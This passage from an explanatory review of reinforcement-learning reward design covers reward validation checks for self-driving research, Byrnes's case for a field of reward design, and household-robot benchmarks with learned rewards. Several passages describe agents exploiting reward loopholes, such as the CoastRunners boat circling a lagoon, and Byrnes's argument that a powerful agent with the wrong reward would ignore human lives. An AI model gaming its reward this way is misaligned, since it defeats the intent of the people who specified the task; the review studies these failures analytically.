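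The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, and the gain had to appear with only one algorithm. The researchers also didn't rerun the participants' own algorithms, so they can't show that the final rewards suited those algorithms especially well.

A larger computer experiment provides stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were correct in the easy layout, and ranked them separately for four algorithms by how well agents learned with each reward. They compared the rankings using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The highest value for any pair of algorithms was 0.25, and the value for PPO and a version of DQN was −0.04. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the unshaped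 task reward.

Hungry Thirsty is only one small task, and the authors say others deserve study. Still, whether a reward leads to fast learning seems to depend on the algorithm too, so a reward copied from someone else's paper may not work with a different algorithm. The authors recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it.

### Eight checks for a reward

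A designer can also check a reward for faults before training. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely, often asking their authors for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding in the driving papers |
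| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; of the eight of these studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A drive that everyone thinks is worse earns more | 7 of 9 rewards gave more for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | Driving earns more than staying parked even when crashes are too frequent | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
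| 4. Loopholes | The trained agent repeats a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one racing car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about doesn't affect the reward | Not counted; ignoring passenger comfort is an example |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted; separate penalties for collisions and repair costs are an example |
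| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make an agent perform better | All 8 papers for which the authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task definition | 9 of 10 |

The second check is to add up the rewards each behaviour earns. In Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car gets 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. A reward published by Min and colleagues (2019), also in the lecture, has the same flaw. It gives a car up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

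The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. These numbers rank the three outcomes correctly. But if one trip in ten ends in a crash, driving still earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Staying parked becomes better only when more than one trip in six ends in a crash. Under the strictest of the published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old before staying parked became the better choice. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

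A bigger crash penalty would correct the reward, but the agent may then learn never to move. If the designer will accept one crash in a million trips, the penalty in this example has to be about 10 million, and an agent that is still learning crashes all the time. The correct reward is again the one that is hard to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the correct penalty in the task reward, but training with a smaller one at first and raising it to the correct value as the driving improves.

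The researchers suspect that they found no blatant loopholes because designers notice those during trial and error and remove them. If so, the remaining faults are mostly hard to see in the agent's behaviour. For example, designers would not have noticed the tolerance for crashes if the trained cars happened to drive well.

The driving rewards examined were for research, mostly in simulators, and one was for a racing video game, so these findings don't describe cars on the road. The checks also take effort, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It judged it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in something as complicated as traffic.

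### Does reward design need its own field?

Knox and colleagues point out that the standard RL textbook spends four paragraphs on how to design a reward when nobody has supplied a measure of success. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this neglect is dangerous. His essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) makes roughly this argument:

1. Researchers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of RL agents, and they may succeed. The human brain, which Byrnes considers an RL agent in a broad sense, is evidence that it can work.
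2. The reward is a tiny part of such an agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent ends up doing. If an agent that learns board games gets +1 for losing instead of winning, it becomes excellent at losing.
3. With the wrong reward, a powerful agent would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die.
4. Nobody knows what the right reward is, and very few people are working on it.

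To hint at why the problem is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds better, but the program can punish only the lies it detects, so the two penalties are the same. Similarly, if the cup robot's reward comes from a camera, a cup hidden from view may count the same as a cup in the bin.

Byrnes suggests studying the brain's own reward system, since people at least sometimes learn compassion and respect for rules. He acknowledges that a safe reward may not exist, and says this would also be worth knowing.

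Commenters on the essay objected to Byrnes's contrast between a person, who learns to drive in about a week, and self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One replied that the person has had years of everyday experience and that people have redesigned cars and roads around human abilities for over a century. Another concluded that these two factors explain most of the gap, and that human rewards aren't obviously better. Byrnes answered that he had never meant to credit the reward. He thinks quite a simple reward could produce an extremely capable agent, and he worries about how that agent would behave. That commenter then doubted that any single number could be safe to maximise, however cleverly designed, because hard optimisation tends to push towards extreme solutions. If that is right, better rewards alone won't make such an agent safe.

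People also disagree about which AI systems the argument covers. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes says it mostly doesn't cover today's large language models, because they get their abilities mainly by imitating human text. A commenter on his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that RL makes up a growing share of these models' training. The commenter also thought optimists would expect such models to keep human-like goals, because they start by imitating people.

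The boat and brick examples support one part of Byrnes's argument, that simple rewards have loopholes and agents find them. Krakovna and colleagues add that better agents may behave worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. But neither example is evidence of ruthlessness. There were no people for the boat to disregard, and inferring indifference to human lives from a high score in a lagoon requires reasoning about agents that do not yet exist.

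Silver, Singh and colleagues were much more hopeful about simple rewards in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. They argued, for example, that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to see, remember, plan and perhaps understand language, so nobody would need to design those abilities separately.

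This thesis conflicts with Byrnes's less than it first appears to, because it concerns what an agent becomes able to do. He agrees that a simple reward could make an agent very capable, but a robot that maximises cleanliness might also lock the cook out of the kitchen. The thesis also doesn't help with sparse rewards. Programs have mastered Go with a reward only for winning or losing, but they played against themselves. One side wins every such game, so even a beginner regularly gets the reward. A robot alone with six cups has no opponent to make early rewards this frequent.

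Mathewson draws the opposite lesson from the same successes, arguing that people should stop writing rewards by hand. He points out that even Go needed someone to choose a precise rule for who has won, and that the Dota and Gran Turismo agents depended on experts adjusting rewards. The real world has no built-in score, and he argues that RL will not work there if every new task needs that much work. He would rather have people judge what agents do, by ranking attempts or describing goals, and train a model of the reward on those judgements.

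He also expects that rewards will "continue to come from humans", so under his proposal people would still have to express what they want, but in a different way. That is probably an improvement for tasks where success is easier to recognise than to define, although agents can exploit a learned reward too.

### What potential-based shaping can fix

A defender of shaping could reply that this is an argument only against careless shaping. Extra rewards based on changes in a potential function are supposed to be safe, and the driving papers didn't use them.

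This reply works for some of the cases. These rewards cancel over a whole episode, so they preserve the ranking of all policies. If holding the brick raised the potential, the robot would still gain nothing overall by clinging to it. The flipped brick would also be harmless, provided the mistake was only in the extra reward. The robot would gain temporarily by tipping the brick over, but only stacking would increase the total.

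However, preserving the ranking of policies doesn't mean that training will find the best one, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's looping agents showed, and the engineer has to use whichever policy training produces.

Potential-based shaping also can't fix a wrong task reward. If OpenAI had added it to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have ranked above finishing the race, and a good potential would probably have led the boat to the lagoon sooner. The cup robot's task reward has a similar flaw. It is 1 whenever all six cups are in the bin, so a robot that quickly hurls them in and splashes cold coffee over the floor gets the same reward earlier than a careful robot does.

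Knox recommends writing the task reward first, without shaping, and keeping shaping rewards in a separate function. The designer can then plot both totals during training. If the shaped total keeps rising while the task total stalls or falls, the agent has probably found a loophole in the shaping. The plot would not reveal the coffee on the floor, because both totals would look perfect.

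## Where learning fails in multi-step household tasks

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 chores, most of them taken from a survey in which 1,461 people rated what they would like robots to do for them. Success in each chore is defined by a list of logical conditions, such as every bottle being inside the bin. The simulator checks these conditions, so they can also serve as a sparse reward.

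### Three chores and three agents

Li and colleagues trained agents on three of the simpler chores: putting two pumpkins in a drawer, throwing two bottles and two cups into a bin, and wiping a dirty table with a wet cloth. They compared three agents, all of which saw camera images:

- **Joint commands:** The first agent turned each image directly into a low-level command for the robot's joints. It learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together.
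- **Ready-made skills:** The second agent chose an *action primitive*, a ready-made skill such as "pick up" or "wipe", and an object to use it on. A motion planner, a program that computes collision-free paths, worked out the movements. This agent learned with PPO.
- **Skills and memory:** The third agent was like the second but also received a three-step history of observations.

| Agent | Pumpkins in drawer | Trash in bin | Wipe table |
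| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint commands | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ready-made skills | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Skills and memory | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

These are success rates, so 0.48 means that 48% of runs succeeded. According to the paper's appendix, the agent in the pumpkin chore earned a reward when one pumpkin was in the drawer. It earned nothing for opening the drawer, which it had to do first. If this description is exact, the reward was slightly easier to reach than full success, which required both pumpkins.

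The first agent had no partial success either. In tests on the trash chore, it drove the robot about 28 metres per run without moving any object. Li and colleagues suggest credit assignment and exploration as possible causes. Exploration seems more likely, because an agent that never touches a bottle has no reward to trace back to its actions.

### What the comparison leaves open

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that long chores require ready-made skills or something similar. The experiment can't establish this, because the first two agents differed in much more than their actions. They used different algorithms. The motion planner also had access to privileged state, namely the position of every object and a list of useful places to drive to. Grasping was easier too, because the simulator attached an object rigidly to the gripper once all the gripper's fingers touched it.

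The agents also had very different amounts of practice. Both trained for 30,000 steps, but a step was a single joint command for the first agent and a whole skill for the second. Wiping the table takes six skills, so the second agent could complete up to 5,000 successful runs. The first agent's test runs on the trash chore lasted 16.67 seconds. If it sent 60 commands a second, the rate Li and colleagues used when measuring the simulator's speed, each run contained 1,000 commands and its whole training amounted to about 30 runs. By comparison, *Skill Transformer* (2023) trained a single policy on a home rearrangement task for 100 million steps.

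The experiment shows that a sparse reward can be enough when someone else supplies the skills. No agent received a shaped reward, so the experiment can't show whether shaping would have helped the first agent succeed. It also didn't test whether more practice would have been enough. It might not have been, since 600,000 random episodes of much simpler arm tasks produced no successes.

Those skills simplified grasping, one of the hardest parts of each chore. When Li and colleagues tested the second agent with fully physical grasping and movement, its success rate fell to 0.0 on all three chores. Grasping caused nearly all of the drop. During training, the simulator had placed the robot at the end of each planned path. When the robot had to travel the whole path but still had help with grasping, success fell only to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.73. The researchers had not retrained the agent for physical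 grasping, and they call a general physical pick-up skill an open research problem. The agent may have kept choosing the right skills while the gripper failed to hold the objects.

### A dense reward for the whole chore

*Habitat 2.0* (2021), an earlier benchmark for tidying simulated homes, comes closer to the missing test. It includes a single policy that turned camera images and joint readings into commands for the arm, gripper and wheels. The policy trained on 5,000 versions of the task with a dense reward. The designers fixed the order of the skills, and at each step the program identified which skill the robot had reached and gave the reward for that skill.

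The alternative was to train each skill separately and run them in a fixed order. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes such chains as more effective than single policies. The researchers also tried hard to improve the single policy by writing better rewards, giving it only one object to move during training, and removing the penalty for collisions. The new policy was much better than the original and learned to carry the object to its destination, but it never learned to let go of it. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm had got stuck at much the same point, holding on to its Lego brick.

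With the methods of the time, a single policy could fail to learn a long household task even when rewards were frequent and followed the correct order of steps.

### Splitting the chore into parts

Another option is to give a sparse reward for each part of the chore. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five tasks for a simulated arm. All the agents learned with PPO and received exact object positions instead of images. The table compares four ways of training them.

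| Task | Parts | One reward at the end | One reward per part | Dense reward for each part | LEACL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 2 | 0% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 5 | 0% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 90.7% |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 6 | 0% | 0% | 29.8% | 89.4% |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 4 | 0% | 8.2% | 21.1% | 60.6% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75.9% |

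Splitting the tasks into parts was not enough. (For the bowl, the paper's text gives 32.8% instead of 11.8%, but both are low.) Heravi and colleagues explain why using the drawer. Once the gripper is near the handle, the next part is to grasp it, and the agent gets no reward until it does. The exploration problem therefore recurs within a single short part.

The dense rewards, which the researchers wrote by hand for each part, worked on the drawer but failed completely on the mug. For the ketchup, results varied so much between training runs that the 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 51 percentage points. Heravi and colleagues say that a reward that works for a bowl can be counterproductive for a ketchup bottle, because the two differ in shape and in how they move. The results fit this explanation, but other differences between the tasks could also explain them. Even a small choice,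 such as whether to measure a lift by the height of the gripper or the object, noticeably changed what the agent did.

They also noticed that agents with dense rewards moved sloppily, making progress without meeting every condition for success.

LEACL keeps the sparse rewards and changes what the agent practises. A language model, GPT-4o mini, divides the task into parts. For each part, it picks settings that affect the difficulty, such as how far the drawer has to open, and lists examples from easy to hard. The agent practises the easy versions first. LEACL clearly beat the dense rewards on four of the five tasks. Practice sequences designed by the researchers did better than the language model's on three tasks, reaching 89% on the mug task.

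This is good evidence that a long manipulation task doesn't always need a dense reward. But someone still has to specify the task in other ways, by defining its parts and deciding what makes each one easier. The language model could use only conditions that people had already programmed.

### The arithmetic of chained skills

Even a well-trained skill sometimes fails, and a chain of skills multiplies the risk. If a chore has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole chore succeeds with probability

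$$P = p^n$$

If a robot completes each step of a ten-step chore 90% of the time, it completes the whole chore about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The trash chore in BEHAVIOR-1K takes at least 16 skills, so at 90% each the robot would complete it at most about 19% of the time. To complete a ten-step chore nine times out of ten, the robot has to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

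If the robot can notice that a step has failed and repeat it once, the step's success rate rises from 90% to 99%. The ten-step chore then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%.

In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) measured how reliable such skills are. They used the three chores from Habitat 2.0 but made grasping realistic, whereas the original simulator moves any object within 15 centimetres straight into the gripper. They wrote dense rewards by hand and trained each skill for 15 to 50 million steps, with a separate policy for every object the robot had to pick up or put down. The policies received depth images and exact positions from the simulator. Opening the kitchen drawer was so hard that they started one training episode in ten with the drawer already partly open.

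In the homes used for training, the skills succeeded in 60% to 89% of attempts. Multiplying the average rates for the skills in each chore gives these rough estimates:

| Chore | Skills in the chain | Product of success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move five objects around the house | 10 | 4.5% |
| Move three groceries out of or into the fridge | 6 | 6.4% |
| Set a table with a bowl from a drawer and an apple from a fridge | 8 | 19% |

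Shukla and colleagues made similar calculations and called them optimistic upper bounds. Their robots did worse than the bounds, even though a perfect planner chose the order of the skills and the simulator teleported them from place to place. The policy for closing the fridge succeeded in 87% of attempts in the training homes but in none in the test homes, where the door opened into a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle.

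### Trouble at the hand-offs

The multiplication is valid only if each skill starts from the kind of situation it was trained on, but in a chain, it starts from whatever the previous skill left behind. In the grocery chore, completion dropped sharply when the robot took its second item from the fridge. Shukla and colleagues think the robot had disturbed the other items while picking up the first.

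Driving causes similar trouble when the robot stops where its arm can't reach the object, since even a perfect grasping skill will then fail. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* deals with this by letting the robot drive while it uses its arm, and by training the navigation skill to reach any point in a suitable area instead of one exact spot. Li and colleagues saw the same problem on a real robot, which failed several manipulation attempts because it had parked badly.

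Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, trained robot skills on human demonstrations of BEHAVIOR-1K chores, then tested them individually and in sequence. An AI agent chose the next skill, and a model that understands images checked whether each one had worked. The skills succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials when they started from clean situations taken from demonstrations. When the agent chained them in ten chores, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps and almost never finished a chore.

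Part of that drop occurs because the success rates of successive steps multiply. Suppose a 12-step plan repeats four skills: drive, pick up, drive, put in. At the success rates from clean starts, a robot that stopped at its first failure would complete 37% of the plan on average. Rui and colleagues' robot was allowed to retry, but on three 12-step chores it completed only 22%, 8% and 0%. This comparison is rough because each success rate comes from at most 35 trials and the real chores use other skills too.

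Stricter checks helped a little. When the checker required the robot to be within arm's reach of an object before moving on, the robot turned on a radio, which it had failed to do before. Most of the remaining failures were in control, because the skills did not work from the positions in which they started. Rui and colleagues suspect that more clean demonstrations would not fix this, because they would add examples of situations the skills can already handle.

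### The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a competition on 50 of the BEHAVIOR-1K chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, recorded by people steering the simulated robot. A chore took a person 6.6 minutes on average, or about 12,000 commands at 30 commands a second, which is ten times the horizon of the cup task. Robots were allowed up to twice the human time.

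BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 entries, which competed on Q-score, the share of a chore's goal conditions that the robot meets. The winner had a Q-score of 0.26 on held-out tests and fully completed the chore in 12.4% of runs. The second entry had 0.25 and 11.4%, and the last four scored zero.

Both leading teams relied mainly on imitation. They started from π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot data to output robot actions. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, consisted of three independent researchers with a budget of about $13,000. They trained the network to reproduce the commands in the demonstrations and used no reward (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*).

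The second team considered RL but decided against letting its robot learn from rewards as it practised. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Openpi Comet* that this takes too many attempts for a simulator that needed between an hour and almost a day to evaluate one chore. Instead, they ran the trained policy from slightly altered starting positions, kept the successful runs and trained on them as extra demonstrations. Over three rounds, this raised the Q-score on public tests from 0.19 to 0.22. The method can work with a sparse signal because the policy had already learned to succeed sometimes through imitation.

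These systems controlled the joints directly, as the failed first agent in the BEHAVIOR-1K experiment did. Ready-made skills are therefore not strictly necessary for long chores if the robot has demonstrations. Performance was still poor in 2025 but improved quickly. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a Q-score of 0.683 and 48.2% full success for the winner of the 2026 challenge, and 37% success in a smaller test of a system controlled by the language model GPT-6 Astra.

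### Is length the obstacle?

After studying their robot's failures, Larchenko and colleagues wrote that task duration "does not appear to be a fundamental obstacle". Long chores had more steps, so the robot rarely finished them, but it often completed part of them. The chores it never finished usually contained either one step that required great precision, which human operators often failed too, or a sequence slightly beyond the model's abilities.

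This is weaker evidence than it seems, because partial credit hides much of the effect of a chore's length. If a robot meets each goal condition 90% of the time, its Q-score averages 0.9 whether the chore has two conditions or 20, but its chance of meeting all of them falls from 81% to 12%. The finding also comes from a single system, and the winners acknowledge that they put winning ahead of careful experiments.

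Adding steps to a task reduces success far more for an untrained robot than for a trained one. A trained robot that completes each step 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time, which is often enough to learn from its successes. An untrained robot that completes each step by luck 10% of the time will complete all ten steps about once in ten billion attempts, so it will practically never receive a reward for finishing the task.

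Longer tasks therefore hinder exploration driven by a sparse reward much more than they hinder control. The winners' robot didn't have to discover how to do any of the chores, because all its demonstrations ended in success. It makes sense that most of the failures the winners saw came from carrying out the steps.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Poor **exploration** is why Heravi and colleagues' agents scored 0% when the only reward came at the end, and probably why the BEHAVIOR-1K agent that issued joint commands never moved an object. Shaping is designed to solve this problem, but demonstrations, easier practice tasks and ready-made skills can also solve it.

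Lack of precision was the largest problem for the winners of the 2025 challenge. They labelled the failures in 15 of the 50 chores and attributed about a third to clumsy grasping or releasing, although they describe the labels as subjective. Li and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot. Even when a person chose every skill, the robot completed the trash chore in only about 22% of 27 runs, and grasping caused around 40% of the failures.

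A dense reward can help an agent learn to grasp, but grasping remains difficult. In one of the chores Shukla and colleagues tested, a policy trained on all the objects picked up a box of crackers in 29% of attempts. The gripper can hold the box only across its shortest side. A policy trained on that box alone, with the same kind of reward, succeeded in 72% of attempts. Better images can also help. Qu and colleagues raised their success rate at turning on a radio from 30% to 60% by giving the policy sharper pictures.

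Memory helps when the right action depends on more than the current camera image. A robot standing at the bin can't see which parts of the room it has already cleared. In the BEHAVIOR-1K trash chore, giving the agent a short history raised its success rate from 42% to 63%. On the real robot, the agent without memory tended to repeat the same action and put nothing in the bin.

The 2025 winners had this problem with the radio, because a robot that has just picked it up sees almost the same image as one that is about to put it back. They divided each chore into 5 to 15 stages and trained the network to estimate the current stage. The program usually moved to the next stage only when two of the last three estimates agreed, so that a single bad estimate would not change the stage.

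**Hand-offs** cause failures when the robot reaches a situation its training didn't cover. The demonstrations in the 2025 challenge were unusually clean, because operators who failed a step went back to its beginning and tried again. The robot therefore had almost no examples of reopening its gripper and trying again after a missed grasp. The winners added a rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled success on selected chores where missed grasps were common. Training on all 50 chores also taught the robot some recoveries, such as picking up dropped objects, that policies trained on a single chore never learned.

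Giving each skill its own dense reward does little to help a robot move from one skill to the next if the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot ends in a state from which the next skill can start. A robot can earn full reward for opening a door and still end up facing away from the object it has to pick up next. A reward for finishing the whole chore does depend on these transitions, but it is sparse.

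## Demonstrations and learned rewards in place of hand-written ones

A robot can learn from a reward given only for finishing the whole task if it already finishes occasionally, and demonstrations can get it to that point. Where demonstrations aren't enough, engineers can train a network on recordings to score the robot's progress, or have a language model write the reward formula. None of these methods requires a person to write a dense reward, but each needs some other specification of what the robot should do.

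### Starting from demonstrations

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a real robot arm from camera images with a yes-or-no reward. For a single used cup, the procedure would be:

1. A person collects pictures of the cup in the bin and of the cup elsewhere, and a network learns to tell them apart. This *success classifier* supplies the reward.
2. The person steers the arm through the task several times, and the program stores these runs.
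3. The robot practises. Each update draws half its examples from the stored demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.
4. The person watches, takes over when the robot gets stuck, and hands control back. The program stores these corrections too.

The robot's first updates already use successful runs, so it has a reward to learn from at once. The second premise of the argument for shaping is that undirected trial and error rarely reaches a distant reward. That is still true, but it no longer applies because a person has found the reward for the robot. The classifier also provides the reward that a simulator would compute from privileged state. Its mistakes still matter, as Mohtasib and colleagues found in their reaching tasks.

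The company Physical Intelligence starts from a much more capable policy. Its π\*0.6 (2025) is a VLA, and lecture slides from Stanford (2026) outline how it improves with experience. The method estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better things went after it than expected from that situation. The VLA then trains to reproduce the recorded actions with the advantage as an extra input. It learns what good and bad actions look like, and in use the engineers ask for good ones. According to the slides, this doubled throughput, roughly the number of tasks the robot completes per hour, compared with further training by imitation. The slides also suggest that learning continuously during practice would need less data, because the robot would encounter its own failures sooner, but more complicated infrastructure.

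A pretrained policy can also help without controlling the robot. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) used a VLA to suggest movements to a PPO agent. The VLA received a camera image at no more than a fifth of the steps, and the program spread each suggested movement over the next few steps. The agent chose its own actions, but training penalised it for differing from the suggestions.

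To isolate the effect of a long horizon, researchers in one study made four simulated tabletop tasks ten times as long. After a fixed amount of practice, plain PPO succeeded in 0.0% of test runs, and PPO with hints from a vision-language-action model (VLA) succeeded in 40.3%. That VLA succeeded about 40% of the time by itself. With hints from a weaker VLA, which succeeded about 10% of the time by itself, PPO succeeded in only 8.3% of runs, so the quality of the VLA mattered a lot here.

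In that test the hints continued throughout training. A separate test used tasks with simplified rewards and let the hints fade as the agent improved, then stop for good. This worked only when the penalty compared directions:

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\langle \mu, a \rangle}{\lVert \mu \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's intended movement and $a$ is the suggested one. The penalty is zero whenever they point the same way, so the agent can learn how far to move. The average success rate was 78.1% with this penalty, 35.3% with one that pushed the agent to match the whole suggested action, and 34.2% with no hints.

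On a real arm, the trained policies lifted objects in 70% of trials and moved them to a target in 80%, compared with 47% and 40% for the VLA. They reoriented a peg in only 20% of trials. The agents learned from exact object positions rather than images, so these experiments do not test the third premise, about the difficulty of learning to see.

A designer can also make the first success easier to reach without demonstrations. *AlphaNIST* trained one policy in simulation on twenty assembly tasks, some with parts as small as 4 mm, and rewarded it only for success. Some episodes started with loose parts, and others with a part already in the gripper or a partly finished assembly that the simulator had saved, so the robot could practise the last steps before it could do the whole task. For the cup robot, a simulator could start an episode with five cups in the bin and the sixth in the gripper.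 In a real kitchen, a person would have to set this up every time.

### When a sparse reward is still too little

Demonstrations do not guarantee that a sparse reward will suffice. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to copy 20 demonstrations of each of 18 long simulated tasks, such as storing an item in a drawer or stacking chairs. The policies succeeded in 7.8% of trials on average. After practising for 200,000 steps per task with a reward only for success, they averaged 6.8%.

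On chair stacking, the copied policy never succeeded, so practice gave it no reward to learn from. On desk wiping it sometimes succeeded, but its success rate went from 20% before practice to 18% after. An attempt could last 500 steps and PPO updated the policy every 2,048 steps, so a typical update covered about four full-length attempts and, on average, less than one success. PPO also discards its experience after each update, while HIL-SERL keeps successful runs and reuses them. That may explain much of the difference in their results, although Chen and colleagues did not test it, and 200,000 steps is little training for PPO.

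With the same demonstrations and the same amount of practice, a learned progress reward raised the average to 31.8%.

### Turning videos into a reward

Stage-Transition Dense Reward (STDR) is a clear example of how to build such a reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. They collect 30 videos of successful runs for each task.
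2. A vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, receives frames from each video and marks where each stage starts and ends. The number of stages, $K$, is a typical count across the videos.
3. A smaller network learns to estimate the current stage $k$, counted from 0, from the last few frames.
4. Another network learns to estimate the progress $p$ within that stage, from 0 to 1. The label for each frame is the share of the stage's time that has passed. Some training videos run partly backwards, so the network also learns what losing progress looks like.
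5. A new policy learns with PPO. At every step it receives a reward of 1 if the task is done, and otherwise

$$R = \frac{k}{K} + \frac{p}{K}$$

Suppose the stages for one cup are reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. Halfway through carrying, two stages are complete ($k = 2$) and the third is half done ($p = 0.5$), so the reward is 0.625. Progress within a stage can add at most 0.25, so reaching the next stage gives at least as much reward as any progress within the current one.

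They compared this reward with several alternatives on three simulated tasks with a cube. The table gives the success rate of the best policy from each training run, averaged over runs.

| Training method | Pull the cube | Push the cube | Pick up the cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse reward | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Copying the same 30 demonstrations | 12.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
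| Hand-written dense reward | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The 30 demonstrations were far more useful for learning a reward than for imitation, though the agents trained on rewards also practiced extensively in simulation. On the first two tasks, the learned reward matched a formula that used exact object positions. On picking up the cube, it was 33 points behind, probably because a grasp is hard to judge from an image in which the gripper is small.

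Both parts of the reward helped. Agents learned more slowly and less consistently when the reward used only the stages, and fewer eventually succeeded when it used a single progress estimate for the whole task.

Yang and colleagues also trained the reward on ten real videos per task and used it to score other videos. The reward rose steadily during successful runs and stayed low when the robot failed, for instance by dropping the object. Two older methods, which score how closely an image resembles the goal, kept giving high rewards to failures. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet trained a real robot with STDR, and the reward of 1 for success still has to come from another source.

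The first three premises of the argument for shaping still hold with STDR, because the agent still learns from rewards and would still fail to find a sparse one. The fourth premise is that someone must supply a denser signal. With STDR, a person does this by recording 30 videos instead of writing a formula.

### Order, objects and setbacks

A picture of a closed drawer doesn't show whether anything is inside. A reward based only on the current image can therefore credit a robot for closing an empty drawer. RoboLongR gives the reward network a memory, so that its score depends on all the camera images since the start of the attempt.

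Successful demonstrations contain no examples of skipped steps, so Chen and colleagues create them. They cut a demonstration into segments and swap two, for instance so that the drawer closes before the item goes in. They train the network to output zero from the first misplaced segment onward. In a test on new demonstrations, it scored the correct version above the reordered one 90% of the time. ReWiND, an earlier learned reward trained on reversed videos, did so 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

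The reward network had trained on 88 other tasks and none of these 18, but the policies started from 20 demonstrations of each of the 18. ReWiND raised success to 22.6% under the same conditions. RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14.2 points on tasks where later steps depended strongly on earlier ones, and by 4.2 points where the order was more flexible. On a real arm, with ten demonstrations and 120 practice episodes per task, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10.

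This sensitivity to order could cause problems for the table of used cups, because the robot is free to clear the cups in any order but the training treats any reordering of a demonstration as a mistake. Yang and colleagues likewise say that STDR suits tasks whose stages come in a consistent sequence.

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, build the reward from objects instead of pixels:

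1. They record 25 videos of each long task, without the robot's commands. The simulator supplies a labelled box around every object.
2. The program turns each frame into a graph of the objects and the distances between them. It leaves the robot out, so that waving the arm doesn't count as progress, and gives more weight to objects that have moved.
3. A network compresses each graph into a vector, and learns to give similar vectors to the same stage of different videos.
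4. The reward is minus the distance between the current vector and the average vector at the end of the videos. A success classifier adds a bonus of 5 when it recognises a finished state.
5. This reward changes in jumps, for example when a drawer opens. The program cuts the videos at the jumps, then trains a separate reward and policy for each part.
6. When the robot carries out the task, a motion planner moves the arm into position between one policy and the next.

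Across four long tasks, this method succeeded 74.4% of the time. A hand-written dense reward for the whole task scored zero on all four, while hand-written dense rewards for each part averaged 49.0%. Splitting up the task therefore accounts for much of the improvement. The further gain from learning the rewards is less certain, because results with the hand-written rewards for each part had a standard deviation of about 40 points between training runs on three of the four tasks.

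With a bonus from the success classifier, the robot succeeded at the task of putting shoes in a box 81.5% of the time. When Protopapa and colleagues removed the bonus, the robot usually opened the box but never completed the task.

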